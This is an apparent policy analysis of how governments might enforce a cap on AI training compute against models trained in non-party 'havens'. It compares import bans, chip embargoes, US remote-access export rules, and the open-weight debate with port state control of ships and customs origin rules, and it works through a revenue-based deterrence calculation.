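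The parties could enforce the cap itself by making compliance with it part of the standard. Every seller, domestic or foreign, would have to prove that its model was trained with no more than 10^25 FLOP, even if local law allowed more, as the haven's law did for Model H. Like a ban on eggs from caged hens, the rule would treat all countries alike, and it would still admit the haven's smaller models.

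But this amendment gives up the main advantage of testing, which is that officials don't need to know a model's training history. The developer of Model H could claim to have used only 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and testing the model's answers would not disprove it. Officials would need evidence from the data centre, in a country whose government had no duty to help them. They would also have to decide whether the compute used for Model H counts toward the total for any model fine-tuned or distilled from it.

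## Two cases against import bans: control the chips, or keep the market open

Officials can test a model or check its origin only after somebody has trained it. Some critics of import bans think that is too late and would keep chips out of havens so that nobody there could train Model H. Others would let foreign models in because they think bans do more harm than they prevent. Both groups doubt the ban but agree on little else, and a government could accept either view without the other.

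### Denying havens the chips

If merely running a model could cause a catastrophe, governments would have to control its use as well as its training. Scher and colleagues expect controls on use to be more invasive, so they want to stop dangerous models from being trained. They also doubt that anyone can control weights after release. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many of these could be downloaded. The draft agreement they published in November 2025 does not restrict the use of such models, because they consider that infeasible. It only caps further training of them at 10^23 FLOP. The use of an open-weight Model H would be just as hard to control.

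Under the draft, anyone in a party state could carry out a new training run below 10^22 FLOP without permission. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer's government would have to submit the code and data in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve the run in writing. Runs above 10^24 FLOP (Model H used 60 times that amount) would be illegal, apart from exceptions that the agreement's technical body could grant for purposes such as medical technology.

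Inspectors cannot watch every computer, so the draft also limits hardware. Any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility that is open to monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. At that rate, training Model H would take about 120 years.

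None of this would bind a haven, so the draft contains separate measures against non-parties. Parties would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and could sell them other advanced chips only with authorisation and tracking. Scher and colleagues think an embargo is feasible because so few companies can make the hardware. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors in them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A haven could not quickly replace these suppliers.

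The embargo would also give states a reason to join, because members could buy chips as long as they accepted monitoring. The draft is stricter about chipmaking equipment, even between parties, because a factory could keep supplying a state with chips long after that state left the agreement, whereas an AI chip is useful for only a few years.

If the embargo failed, the parties would turn to diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions, and then perhaps to other ways of disrupting the haven's work. Refusing to buy Model H could be one of those sanctions.

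A developer in a haven might also rent chips in a party state over the internet. The draft would allow this, since inspectors would already be monitoring those chips for forbidden training. In their notes, Scher and colleagues consider also barring non-parties from renting chips or using the parties' models online. Both steps would restrict what a haven may buy, but its developers could still sell Model H to customers in party states.

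### The American rule on rented chips

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not legally buy the best American chips could often rent them abroad. The US Commerce Department had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, greatly narrowed that exemption with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November.

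The rule restricts computing power for companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre will give such companies more than a set amount of computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed, which equals about 758 H100s by the conversion in Scher and colleagues' draft. Data centres that work together count as one, and an operator that later turns its chips over to such customers also needs a licence.

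Under the assumptions used for Model H, 758 H100s would take 38 days to perform 10^24 FLOP and a little over a year to reach the parties' cap of 10^25. Training Model H on them would take more than six years. The limit would make Model H impractical, but a Chinese company could stay below it and still train a model that the draft agreement would prohibit.

The American rule is milder in other ways. Officials will consider licence applications case by case, whereas the draft agreement presumes refusal. Data centres that already served these customers have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence. The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what a shopper or social media user sees.

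The rule also depends on who the customer is, not on how large a model the customer trains. A French company could train Model H in a Japanese data centre without triggering this control. An operator that gave a Chinese company access to 1,000 H100s would need a licence even if the company trained only small models. The rule is evidence that a government can regulate rented computing power abroad, but it does not enforce a compute cap.

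The case of Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, helps to explain why Washington acted. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), Megaspeed is suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. It also rents computing power in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese companies. The older controls covered shipments of chips but mostly did not cover such rentals.

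The new rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned companies that meet reporting requirements. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the Commerce Department may respond with penalties, including import restrictions, if a country tolerates evasion. So even a policy aimed at chips may need a trade penalty to enforce it.

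### Chips that are already in the haven

An embargo cannot remove the chips a haven already has. If the developer of Model H had its 10,000 H100s before the embargo began and they lasted another four years, it could train eight models the size of Model H. Governments can also be reluctant to act against installed chips. American guidance from May 2026 did not require data centres to stop using advanced chips they had received without a valid licence, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026).

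The parties would also have to find the chips. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate a data centre with about 10,000 H100s, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect difficulty below 100. The centre that trained Model H is near the bottom of the range they think could be found. They also cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for four years, a developer could match Model H in 174 days with about 120 H100s. The draft restricts research to slow this trend, but a haven would not have to obey those restrictions either.

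Smuggling could add to the haven's chip supply. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, before the US Department of Justice broke it up. At about $31,000 a chip, the 2025 price implied by the draft agreement, $160 million would buy around 5,000 H100s, half of what Model H required.

A haven might also find another chip supplier. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released the open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reports that the model runs on Alibaba's chips and on a platform built with Huawei's. This is only weak evidence that a developer could train such a model without Nvidia's chips, because training is more demanding than running a finished model and Moonshot has not disclosed which chips it used to train Kimi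 K3. But if China stayed outside the agreement, its chipmakers could in time supply other havens.

Even the existing suppliers may not keep restricting exports. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced the presumption that officials would refuse exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China with case-by-case review. ABC News reports that in November President Trump suggested his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. An embargo can fail because members want to sell chips or avoid conflict with a customer, just as an import ban can fail because they want to buy Model H.

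Chip controls would probably do more than an import ban to prevent large training runs, because chips are scarce and physical. But once a run has succeeded, the draft's compute limits would do little to restrict the resulting model. For example, fine-tuning Model H on medical text would fall below even the lower threshold, so a firm would not need permission for it. A rule on the model itself, such as an import ban, could serve as a backup. It would be most useful against hosted access, because Scher and colleagues' doubts about controlling released weights apply to an import ban too.

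### The case for an open market

The most thorough public argument over banning foreign models took place in the United States in the summer of 2026. The release of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that was nearly as good as the best American models and cheaper to use, revived efforts within the Trump administration to restrict Chinese models. The United States had no compute cap, and supporters of restrictions instead cited security risks and alleged theft of American technology. Most of their opponents' arguments would still apply to a ban on Model H, because customers would lose a useful model whatever the reason for the ban.

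On 22 July, nearly 200 startups, organised as the Little Tech Association, wrote to the president and other officials that losing foreign models would amount to a "tax on intelligence", according to IT之家's *200家硅谷初创联名反对白宫政府封禁中国开源AI模型* (2026). They argued that American startups would pay more and have fewer models to choose from, while their foreign competitors went on using the Chinese ones. They added that a ban on American use would not stop the models from spreading.

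The startups also warned that a ban would strengthen the largest AI companies, killing hundreds of firms and handing the market to Anthropic (Constantin, *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*, 2026). They did not oppose every restriction. Harry Godfrey, who runs the association, asked for a "scalpel rather than sledgehammer" (华侨网, *美國近200家初創企業聯名上書特朗普*, 2026).

Two days later, larger companies including Nvidia, Palantir and Meta followed with an open letter warning that premature restrictions on open-weight models would undermine competition and drive more users to Chinese systems (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models*). More than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August (EconoTimes, 2026, *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits*). Restrictions could drive users to Chinese models only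 if they made American models harder to get, so the letter defended open weights more than Chinese imports.

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued that openness makes AI safer. *致信总统表达立场，坚持要用中国模型，美初创企业反对搞涉中国AI禁令* (环球网, 2026) reports his remarks that outside researchers can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and build defences. Huang also thought that a world with only one model would be very fragile, because one flaw or attack could affect everyone. Nvidia had a commercial interest in this view, since cheap models increase demand for chips. But the point about research is sound, because a complete ban on Model H would prevent safety researchers in the party states from studying a model that their governments considered too dangerous to make. The parties could solve this by exempting research, so the argument supports narrowing the ban rather than abandoning it.

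### Safety as a cover for protection

Chinese critics saw the proposed restrictions as protectionism. In *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), the technology analyst Ma Jihua attributes them to American anxiety about a weakening monopoly. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of International Trade and Economic Cooperation, says that protectionist measures would distort the American market and slow American progress. Lin Jian, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, said in July that China opposes turning technology and trade into political tools. People's Daily Online's *Why Chinese open-source AI models are indispensable to U.S. tech players* (2026) describes the startups' letter as a vote of confidence in Chinese open-source AI.

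All of these statements come from officials or appeared in state media, and China has an interest in an open American market. Its own rules also provide for technical measures against foreign AI services that break them. But some supporters of action against Chinese developers share the concern about protectionism. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, would sanction Chinese companies that use large-scale fraud to extract abilities from American models, but would not punish distillation itself, which the whole industry uses. Fedasiuk argues that limiting American developers to models that nobody can distil would artificially protect two or three leading companies at everyone else's expense.

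The reasons given for restrictions have also changed. Zhang, citing Axios, reports that the Commerce Department circulated draft rules in 2025 that would have used its supply-chain powers against Chinese open-source models. In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Anthropic's Fable model on an industrial scale. Some researchers doubted that distillation could explain Kimi K3. 华侨网 points out that public access to Fable had resumed only on 1 July, about two weeks before Kimi K3 appeared. The dates do not settle whether Moonshot copied anything, but the government's changing reasons for restricting the same models make it easier to suspect protectionism.

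A compute cap would give the parties a more consistent reason for the ban, because the same cap would limit their own companies. But the ban would still shield those companies from a better competitor, so they would have reason to support it whether or not it reduced training in havens. Governments would need some evidence that it did reduce that training to show that the ban was more than protectionism.

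### Losing sight of users and influence over states

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, is more concerned about countries that cannot train large models. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer AI chips. Open-weight models give the rest one of their few chances to adapt advanced AI to their own needs without sending data abroad. If governments restrict these models without offering an alternative, Gomes expects people to use them through informal channels, depend more on foreign cloud companies, or turn to providers beyond the reach of Western regulators.

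Gomes cites a 2025 survey in which 69 percent of organisations suspected or had evidence that their employees were using prohibited AI tools. It concerned workplace rules, which people may break more readily than national law, and suspicion does not prove use. The survey still suggests a ban could leave authorities knowing less about who uses a model and for what.

Gomes also argues that restricting open weights addresses only part of the danger. In one experiment, researchers weakened a model's safety training by fine-tuning it on only ten examples, for less than $0.20. They used OpenAI's service, so keeping weights private does not remove the problem if customers can still fine-tune the model.

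Excluding a haven's developers could also reduce the parties' influence. A developer shut out of the European Union would have no commercial reason to appoint a representative there or answer the Commission's questions. Poorer non-parties that relied on Model H might side with the haven when the parties asked them to join the cap.

Gomes still wants open models to be governed. The paper proposes chips with built-in mechanisms that can verify what the chips are running and limit unapproved work. On this point, Gomes is closer to the supporters of chip controls than to the startups. The proposal would take time to work because older chips without these mechanisms would remain in use.

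### What an open market rewards

Under a compute cap, admitting Model H would reward its developer for using compute that competitors in the party states are legally barred from using. If there were no cap, a cheap and capable foreign model might just come from a more efficient company.

Customers in those states could also pay for the next model. Training Model H took about 42 million chip-hours, which would cost roughly $84 million if each chip rented for $2 an hour. A million subscribers could repay that in a year if each brought in $7 a month after running costs. Part of the purpose of a ban is to reduce this income, so its supporters can concede the startups' point that a ban would not stop the model from spreading.

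The income a ban would remove depends on how the developer releases the model. If Model H is available only as a hosted service, every customer in the party states brings in revenue. If the weights are free to download, most users pay the developer nothing, and a ban on downloads would be harder to enforce and cost the haven less. A party could ban hosted access and allow downloads, but that would encourage developers to release their weights.

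The parties could also reduce the cost to their own firms by offering models trained under the cap through monitored cloud services with subsidised access. Gomes suggests that such services would keep more users where auditors can see them, and the subsidy would answer much of the startups' complaint about price. Customers who wanted Model H for capabilities the permitted models lacked would still have a reason to look for it elsewhere.

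## Does refusing entry change conduct abroad? Evidence from port state control of ships

A ban on Model H would merely protect local firms unless it led developers abroad to train fewer models above the cap. No compute cap is in force, so the closest long-running precedent is in shipping. Since the 1980s, ports have inspected, detained and banned foreign ships for breaking rules that the ships' own governments failed to enforce.

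### How shipowners choose their regulator

Every merchant ship sails under the flag of the country that registered it. On the high seas, only that flag state may normally enforce rules on board, so it is responsible for safety, pollution control and working conditions. Shipowners can choose their flag state. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state but does not define the term, and an international tribunal ruled in 1999 that the lack of such a link does not entitle other states to challenge a ship's registration.

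A ship flies a flag of convenience when it is registered in a country with light rules and little link to its owner. In the 1920s, American owners registered ships in Panama to keep serving alcohol to passengers during Prohibition, according to *Countering Shadow Fleet Activity through Flag State Reform*, a paper from RUSI, a British defence think tank. Today more than 70 percent of the world's merchant fleet, measured by carrying capacity, flies flags of convenience. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands account for over 40 percent.

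These registries resemble compute havens. The host state earns fees while other countries bear much of the risk of a wreck or an oil spill. But changing flags is much easier than moving a training run. An owner can re-register a ship within days, whereas the developer of Model H needed a data centre with 10,000 chips.

Rules that depend on a ship's flag are therefore easy to escape. The campaign group NGO Shipbreaking Platform (2015) raised this objection to rules on scrapping old ships, since an owner can switch to a non-party's flag before selling a ship for scrap. A cap that binds only developers in party states has the same weakness.

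### From inspection to ban

A ship has to enter ports to load and unload, and the port's government has power over it while it is there. Port state control is the inspection and detention of foreign ships by the country whose port they enter. Fourteen European countries agreed to coordinate it in the Paris Memorandum of 1982. Twenty-seven maritime authorities now belong, although Russia is suspended, according to Paris MoU's *The Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control*. Eight similar agreements cover most other coasts. Without joint action, a strict port could lose traffic to a lenient neighbour.

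The members enforce existing treaties on safety, pollution and labour, and each applies only those its own state has joined. The clause most relevant to a compute cap covers ships whose flag state has not joined a treaty. Paris MoU's *1982 Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control* (1982), as later amended, gives such ships "no more favourable treatment" than others. Because they lack the treaty's certificates, inspectors examine them in more detail and can restrict them until they are about as safe as a ship that complies. Paris MoU (2023) guidance on air pollution repeats this principle. Staying outside a treaty therefore does not exempt a flag state's ships from it in the ports of members that have joined.

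Inspectors cannot board every ship, so a shared database gives each one a risk profile. The profile depends on the ship's type, age and flag, and on its defects and detentions over the past 36 months. It also depends on the record of the company that manages the ship and on the ship's classification society, a private body that surveys ships and issues certificates on behalf of flag states. Members must inspect the highest-priority ships.

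If an inspector finds a clearly hazardous defect, the authority detains the ship until the owner repairs it, or lets it sail to a repair yard. The owner pays for the inspection, and an appeal does not release the ship. *The Inspection Iceberg*, by RightShip, a company that vets ships for risk, counts more than 77,400 inspections worldwide in 2025, of which 3.6 percent led to detention. A detained ship lost 5.6 days on average, at an estimated cost of $15,000 a day, or about $84,000 in all.

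A ship is banned after its third detention within 24 months if its flag is on the Memorandum's grey list, or within 36 months if its flag is on the black list. The first ban lasts at least three months and the second at least twelve. Another detention brings a third ban of at least 24 months, which becomes permanent unless the ship has moved to a white-listed flag and a well-rated management company, among other conditions. Maritime Professional's *Third Strike, Mansour Is Out* (2014) reports that the Mansour M, a Moldovan-flagged ship, received its third ban in 2014 after earlier bans in 2011 and 2013.

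Bans are rare. Paris MoU (2026) figures show 19 in 2025, when 4.18 percent of inspections ended in detention.

The three lists rate flags by their detentions over a rolling three-year period, provided that inspectors have examined at least 30 of their ships' calls. The published limits fit a simple statistical test. It treats a detention rate of 7 percent as normal and blacklists a flag whose count is higher than bad luck would produce about one time in twenty. For n inspections, the limit is roughly

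0.07n + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(0.07 × 0.93 × n).

Ships flying Cameroon's flag had 44 detentions in 138 inspections, according to Paris MoU's *Black List* (2026). The limit for that number of inspections is 15. Ships flying Tanzania's flag had 59 detentions in 205 inspections. Hansa, a German shipping magazine, counts ten black, 19 grey and 40 white flags in the current lists.

Some flags of convenience have low detention rates. Paris MoU's *White List* (2026) reports that inspectors detained ships from the Bahamas in 2.5 percent of inspections and ships from Malta in 2.8 percent. A registry can therefore attract foreign owners with low taxes and simple paperwork while meeting safety rules. A state could likewise attract AI developers with cheap power and quick permits while enforcing the cap, if access to the parties' markets was worth more to it than the largest training runs.

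### What happens to a ship after an inspection

Cariou, Mejia and Wolff (2008), in *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections*, analysed 4,080 records from the Swedish Maritime Administration for 1996 to 2001. In 874 repeat inspections, the number of reported defects was 63 percent lower than at the ship's previous inspection.

The inspection probably did not cause all of that fall. Inspectors choose ships partly because they expect to find problems, and a ship caught in unusually bad condition will tend to look better next time even if its owner changes little. The repeat sample also leaves out ships that never came back. If the worst ones went to other ports, inspections would look more effective than they were.

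A later study by the same researchers, *Vessels at risk and the effectiveness of Port State Control inspections* (Mejia, Cariou and Wolff, 2010), covers 42,071 inspections by countries around the Indian Ocean between 2002 and 2009. More than 60 percent of ships with defects improved between one inspection and the next, about 10 percent stayed the same and around 30 percent got worse. But the same kinds of defect tended to return. A fire-safety defect at one inspection raised the chance of another at the next by about 17 percentage points, and by a further 11 points on ships more than 25 years old. Mejia and colleagues think such repairs cost more on old ships.

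Over the same period, the detention rate in the region rose from 5.6 percent in 2002 to 10 percent in 2008. Individual ships may have improved after inspections while others deteriorated or worse ones arrived. Inspectors may also have become stricter.

European ports saw a better trend. SWZ Maritime, a Dutch trade journal, reports that recorded defects under the Paris Memorandum fell from about 80,000 to 41,000 between 2008 and 2017, while members began to choose ships for inspection by risk. Members also carried out fewer inspections, so defects per inspection fell less sharply, from 3.3 to 2.3. The detention rate fell from roughly 5 percent to 4 percent and has since stayed close to that. A newer fleet or better-run companies could explain part of the improvement.

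It is harder to show that inspections prevent accidents. TradeWinds, a shipping newspaper, reports a study in which more than 70 percent of ships in serious incidents in 2020 or 2021 had not been inspected that year. This suggests that inspectors miss many risky ships, but the figure means little without the share of all ships that went uninspected.

Shipowners may also take more risks when shipping is more profitable. *Economic Cycles and Regulatory Compliance* (Kokosalakis, Merika and Syriopoulos, 2026) compared monthly detention rates in the Paris and Tokyo regions with freight prices from 2010 to 2021. Detention rates tended to be higher when freight prices were high, perhaps because owners put off maintenance or kept old ships in service. Monthly data cannot show why any particular owner acted. But if higher profits weaken compliance at sea, a penalty that deters developers of less profitable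 AI models may not deter those with very profitable ones.

### Do blacklisted flags improve?

A blacklisted registry has a commercial reason to reform, because its customers face more inspections and quicker bans. Marine Link's *Paris MoU Issues Report on Port State Control* (2014) lists five flags that rose from black to grey that year: Georgia, Lebanon, Libya, Albania, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. But Marine Link reported that Saint Kitts and Nevis was back on the black list in 2015, and it is there today. A decade of bad ratings has not been enough to reform Tanzania's registry, which was the worst performer for the third year running in 2015 and is now second worst.

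Even a real rise in the rankings is hard to interpret. A registry can improve its rating by making owners repair their ships, or by expelling the worst ships, which can then register elsewhere and keep sailing in the same dangerous condition.

Cariou and Wolff (2011), in *Do Port State Control Inspections Influence Flag- and Class-hopping Phenomena in Shipping?*, studied six years of inspection data on 7,500 ships. They found that ships in worse condition were more likely to change flag and classification society, as were ships that had changed before. One would expect this if owners were trying to avoid inspectors, but a ship in bad condition may also change flag because somebody has bought it cheaply.

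The study did not measure whether substandard ships moved to more lenient ports, though their operators would have had some reason to send them there. *Port state control inspections in the European Union* examined 32,206 inspections from 2014 and 2015 and found that countries differed significantly in how often inspectors found defects or detained ships, even though all the countries followed the Paris rules. If party states enforced a ban on Model H this unevenly, its developer would look for customers in the most lenient ones.

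### The dark fleet

The clearest failure of maritime enforcement is the dark fleet, also called the shadow fleet. It consists mostly of old tankers with obscure owners, and it carries oil from Russia, Iran and Venezuela in breach of sanctions. The fleet grew quickly after Western governments restricted trade in Russian oil in 2022. Brunila's *Flags of Deceit* cites estimates of up to 1,942 ships, which would be 18 to 19 percent of the world's tanker fleet and carry up to 17 percent of seaborne crude oil.

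Port state control was not designed to enforce oil sanctions, and a tanker can breach them without having any safety defects. The dark fleet is still a useful test of exclusion, because it continues to operate despite losing access to many Western ports and services. A tanker can load in Russia and deliver to a buyer in a country that does not apply the sanctions, such as India, without entering a port that would refuse it. Some crews also transfer oil from one ship to another at sea.

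Registries have responded to pressure. RUSI reports that Panama has removed more than 650 ships from its register since 2019 and announced that it would no longer register tankers over 15 years old. But other registries have accepted the ships that established ones expelled. After Liberia removed tankers belonging to the Russian state company Sovcomflot, they quickly moved to Gabon's register, which was run by a private company in the United Arab Emirates.

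Brunila traced this movement in February 2026 data on 797 sanctioned ships, which had a median of three previous flags. Ships with several past or present flags count fractionally toward each. On this measure, the Marshall Islands lost about 70 ships and gained four, while Malta lost 50 and gained one. Sierra Leone gained 62 and lost five, and Cameroon gained 52 and lost three. Some of these changes may reflect ordinary sales. Panama remained a large destination as well as a source. Cameroon has since begun removing sanctioned ships in large numbers, but they may just move to another registry.

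RUSI cites a finding that nearly 40 percent of tankers linked to Iran sail under false flags, claiming a registration they do not have. Fraudulent insurers sell such ships worthless certificates. In April 2025, Estonia detained the tanker Kiwala because Djibouti had no record of registering it. Ships that avoid the coasts of hostile states are less likely to be detained.

The dark fleet shows how a ban can change the conduct of many states without stopping the activity. Panama and Liberia had a legitimate business to protect and gave way to pressure, while smaller registries saw a chance to earn money from the ships Panama and Liberia expelled. A compute cap would face the same problem, since a developer needs only one willing haven with enough chips.

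Exclusion has also made the oil trade harder to observe, and critics of import bans expect the same for AI. Banned tankers now have their own registries, insurers and trading routes, so Western authorities have fewer ways to inspect or influence them. RUSI proposes that the FATF, the anti-money-laundering body that Trager and colleagues took as a model for certifying countries, should assess ship registries too. This would put pressure on flag states through the financial system, which reaches ships that avoid Western ports.

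### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Port state control applies the same safety standard to every ship, whatever its flag. Port states inspect ships from poorly performing flag states more often and are quicker to ban them, but a sound ship can enter port even if its flag state is on the black list. Party states could copy this for AI by demanding more evidence from developers in havens without banning all their models.

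The methods that make this work at sea would be less effective against Model H.

| | A foreign ship | Model H |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with the party state | Must enter port to deliver cargo | Can serve users from servers abroad |
| What an inspection reveals | Most defects that matter | Abilities and behaviour, but not where it was trained |
| How to correct a breach | Repair the ship | No repair undoes the training run |
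| Identity | A permanent number, whatever the flag | No permanent number; others can alter and rename copies |
| Number of copies | One | Unlimited if the weights are public |
| Private pressure | Insurers, classification societies and cargo owners | Perhaps cloud companies and large customers |

It is especially important that Model H cannot be repaired to comply. In most port enforcement, inspectors find a defect and hold the ship until the owner fixes it. The owner of a ship with a broken fire door can comply by paying for a repair, which usually costs much less than continuing to trade is worth. The developer of Model H can comply only by withdrawing the finished model and selling a smaller one instead. The parties would therefore have to rely on bans from the start, and they would be asking developers to give up far more than most shipowners do.

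Much of the pressure on ships also comes from private companies. Large oil companies check tankers before hiring them, and Kokosalakis and colleagues think this helps explain why the average detention rate in the Paris region was only 1.6 percent for tankers, compared with 4 percent for all ships. An oil company may be blamed if an unsafe tanker it hired spills oil. A business that uses Model H has no similar reason to care how many FLOP were used to train the model, unless the law makes the business liable or the ban threatens to cut off its access to the model.

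A hosted model resembles a ship in one way that helps the parties. A shipowner needs repeated access to ports, and a developer that sells hosted access needs its customers to keep connecting, so either can lose future income if a state refuses entry.

### How much revenue a ban would have to remove

A calculation shows when a ban would make training Model H unprofitable. Let s be the parties' share of a model's potential worldwide revenue, and let q be the fraction of the parties' portion that the ban actually removes. A haven-trained model then keeps 1 − sq of its potential revenue.

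Suppose the developer could instead train a lawful model and sell it everywhere. If the two cost the same, Model H is the better investment only if its potential worldwide revenue is more than 1/(1 − sq) times what the lawful model would earn. With s = 0.7 and q = 0.9, Model H keeps 37 percent of its potential revenue, so that potential revenue would have to be more than 2.7 times the lawful model's. If q is only 0.4, Model H keeps 72 percent and the threshold falls to 1.4 times. How high q can be depends on how well governments can block each route into their markets.

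The size of the coalition matters just as much:

| Parties' share of world revenue (s) | Multiple needed if q = 0.9 | Multiple needed if q = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 1.6 |
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

The multiple rises steeply as the ban approaches complete coverage. A well-enforced ban by a coalition with 90 percent of the market would be a serious deterrent, but one by a group of middle powers with 30 percent would have little effect. Nobody knows what multiple a model like H could achieve. It could be high if most customers want only the best model, especially since the cap would prevent firms in party states from offering a rival of the same size.

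Training costs make Model H somewhat less attractive. At $2 per chip-hour, its training run cost $84 million, compared with $12.6 million for a lawful model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP. If the lawful model would earn $500 million worldwide, then with s = 0.7 and q = 0.9, Model H would need potential revenue of about $1.54 billion to match the lawful model's profit. That is 3.1 times the lawful model's revenue, up from 2.7 times without training costs.

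Model H would need less revenue to be worth training if the developer sold the lawful model in party states and Model H everywhere else. Under a perfect block (q = 1), the developer would still earn 70 percent of $500 million, or $350 million, in party states. To make the second training run worthwhile, Model H would have to earn $234 million in the rest of the world, enough to replace the lawful model's $150 million in sales there and cover its own $84 million training cost. Since the rest of the world is 30 percent of the market, Model H's potential worldwide revenue would have to be $780 million, or 1.6 times that of the lawful model, compared with 3.8 times if the developer sold Model H alone under the same block.

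The gap between 1.6 and 3.8 measures how much deterrence the parties would gain by refusing every model from a firm that exceeds the cap. Port authorities already take a milder step of this kind by raising the risk rating of every ship whose management company has a poor record. But shipping companies can escape a poor record by using new names and owners, and an AI developer could similarly set up a separate company to train Model H.

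The calculation also holds only if the developer wants to make money. A state that builds a model for its army or intelligence services would ignore the calculation, and a government could subsidise a commercial developer for prestige or security. The Paris Memorandum's inspection regime is similarly limited to merchant ships. Restricting market access could at most deter very large training runs undertaken for profit.

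### Evidence that could settle the question

Researchers could use shipping records to better test whether exclusion changes a government's conduct, by comparing flags that narrowly entered the black list with flags that narrowly avoided it. The two groups should have been similar beforehand, so if the blacklisted flags improved faster over the next few years, the listing would be a likely cause. Registries could also improve their records just by expelling their worst ships, so researchers would have to follow each ship by its permanent number to see whether it was repaired, scrapped or registered elsewhere.

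For AI, developers' accounts could show how much of their revenue comes from each country, which would give a realistic value for s. Developers that sell both large and small models also know how much more customers pay for the larger ones. That information would help estimate whether Model H could earn 1.4 or 2.7 times as much as a lawful model.

The best evidence on whether market bans change how developers train models would come from a ban that developers could avoid by keeping their training runs below a cap. Researchers could compare the largest runs of developers that depended heavily on the closed market with those of developers that sold little there. If only the first group cut back, the ban would probably be the reason. Researchers would also have to check whether other developers or governments carried out the abandoned runs instead. Existing government restrictions on Chinese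 models cannot provide a full test, because a Chinese developer would not regain access by training a smaller model.

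## What would count as a model's origin? Tests borrowed from customs law

A ban on haven-trained models needs an origin rule, a legal test that assigns a product to one country. An inspector can read a ship's flag and permanent number, but models have no national registration, and firms in several countries may have worked on a model before it goes on sale. Customs authorities already have origin rules for goods, because tariffs and import bans often depend on where a product comes from.

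### How customs law chooses a country

The easiest case is a product that comes entirely from one country, such as coffee beans grown and picked in Ethiopia. Customs lawyers call such a product "wholly obtained". The Eurasian Economic Commission's rules for trade with Singapore, for example, apply the term only to goods produced or obtained entirely in one party.

If several countries contributed to a product, it comes from the one where it last underwent a "substantial transformation". Governments everywhere accept this principle, according to a WTO text in the Centre for International Law's *Rules of Origin* (2016), but they apply it in different ways. Some ask whether the product has moved to a different category in the tariff schedule, some ask what share of its value the country added, and some list the manufacturing operations that count. American courts ask whether the work produced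 an article with a new name, character or use. That test goes back to a 1908 case in which the Supreme Court decided that imported corks were still corks after a brewer had cleaned and coated them for beer bottles.

The tests can give different origins for the same roasted coffee. Suppose a German company buys raw Ethiopian beans for $5 a kilogram, roasts them and sells them for $12.

- The roasted coffee is not wholly obtained in either country.
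- Roasting turns a hard green seed into something people can brew, so the new-use test probably points to Germany, although the name "coffee" has not changed.
- Raw and roasted coffee share the tariff heading 0901, so a rule that requires a change of heading leaves the coffee Ethiopian. (A heading is the first four digits of a tariff code, as MITI's *Annex 2 Product Specific Rules (HS 2017)*, from Malaysia's trade ministry, explains.) At six digits the codes differ, and a rule written at that level would make the coffee German.
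- Germany added $7 of the $12, or 58 percent, which is enough if the rule asks for half.

Many trade agreements also allow a small amount of foreign material that fails the test, often up to 10 percent of the product's value, so a table can keep its origin even if its screws are imported.

*Rules of Origin, Trade, and Customs* concludes that no simple, standard rule determines a product's nationality. An international customs convention describes the main techniques, but Japan's trade ministry, METI, notes that states may decline the annex on origin, so it has little binding force. WTO members began work on common rules in 1995 and have not finished. Until they do, the WTO's agreement on origin mainly requires each government to define its own tests clearly. The parties to a compute cap would therefore have some freedom to write a rule for models.

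### The same tests applied to a fine-tuned model

Suppose a firm in a party state fine-tunes Model H for medical use, and a company in a third country sells the medical model to hospitals under its own brand. No customs test assigns the model to the third country, because selling a product does not transform it. Some tests assign it to the country where Model H was trained, and others to the party state where it was fine-tuned.

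| Test | Origin of the medical model | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wholly obtained | No country | A definition that considers only where training took place still finds two countries |
| New name, character or use | Party state | The haven, if "character" means the model's general abilities |
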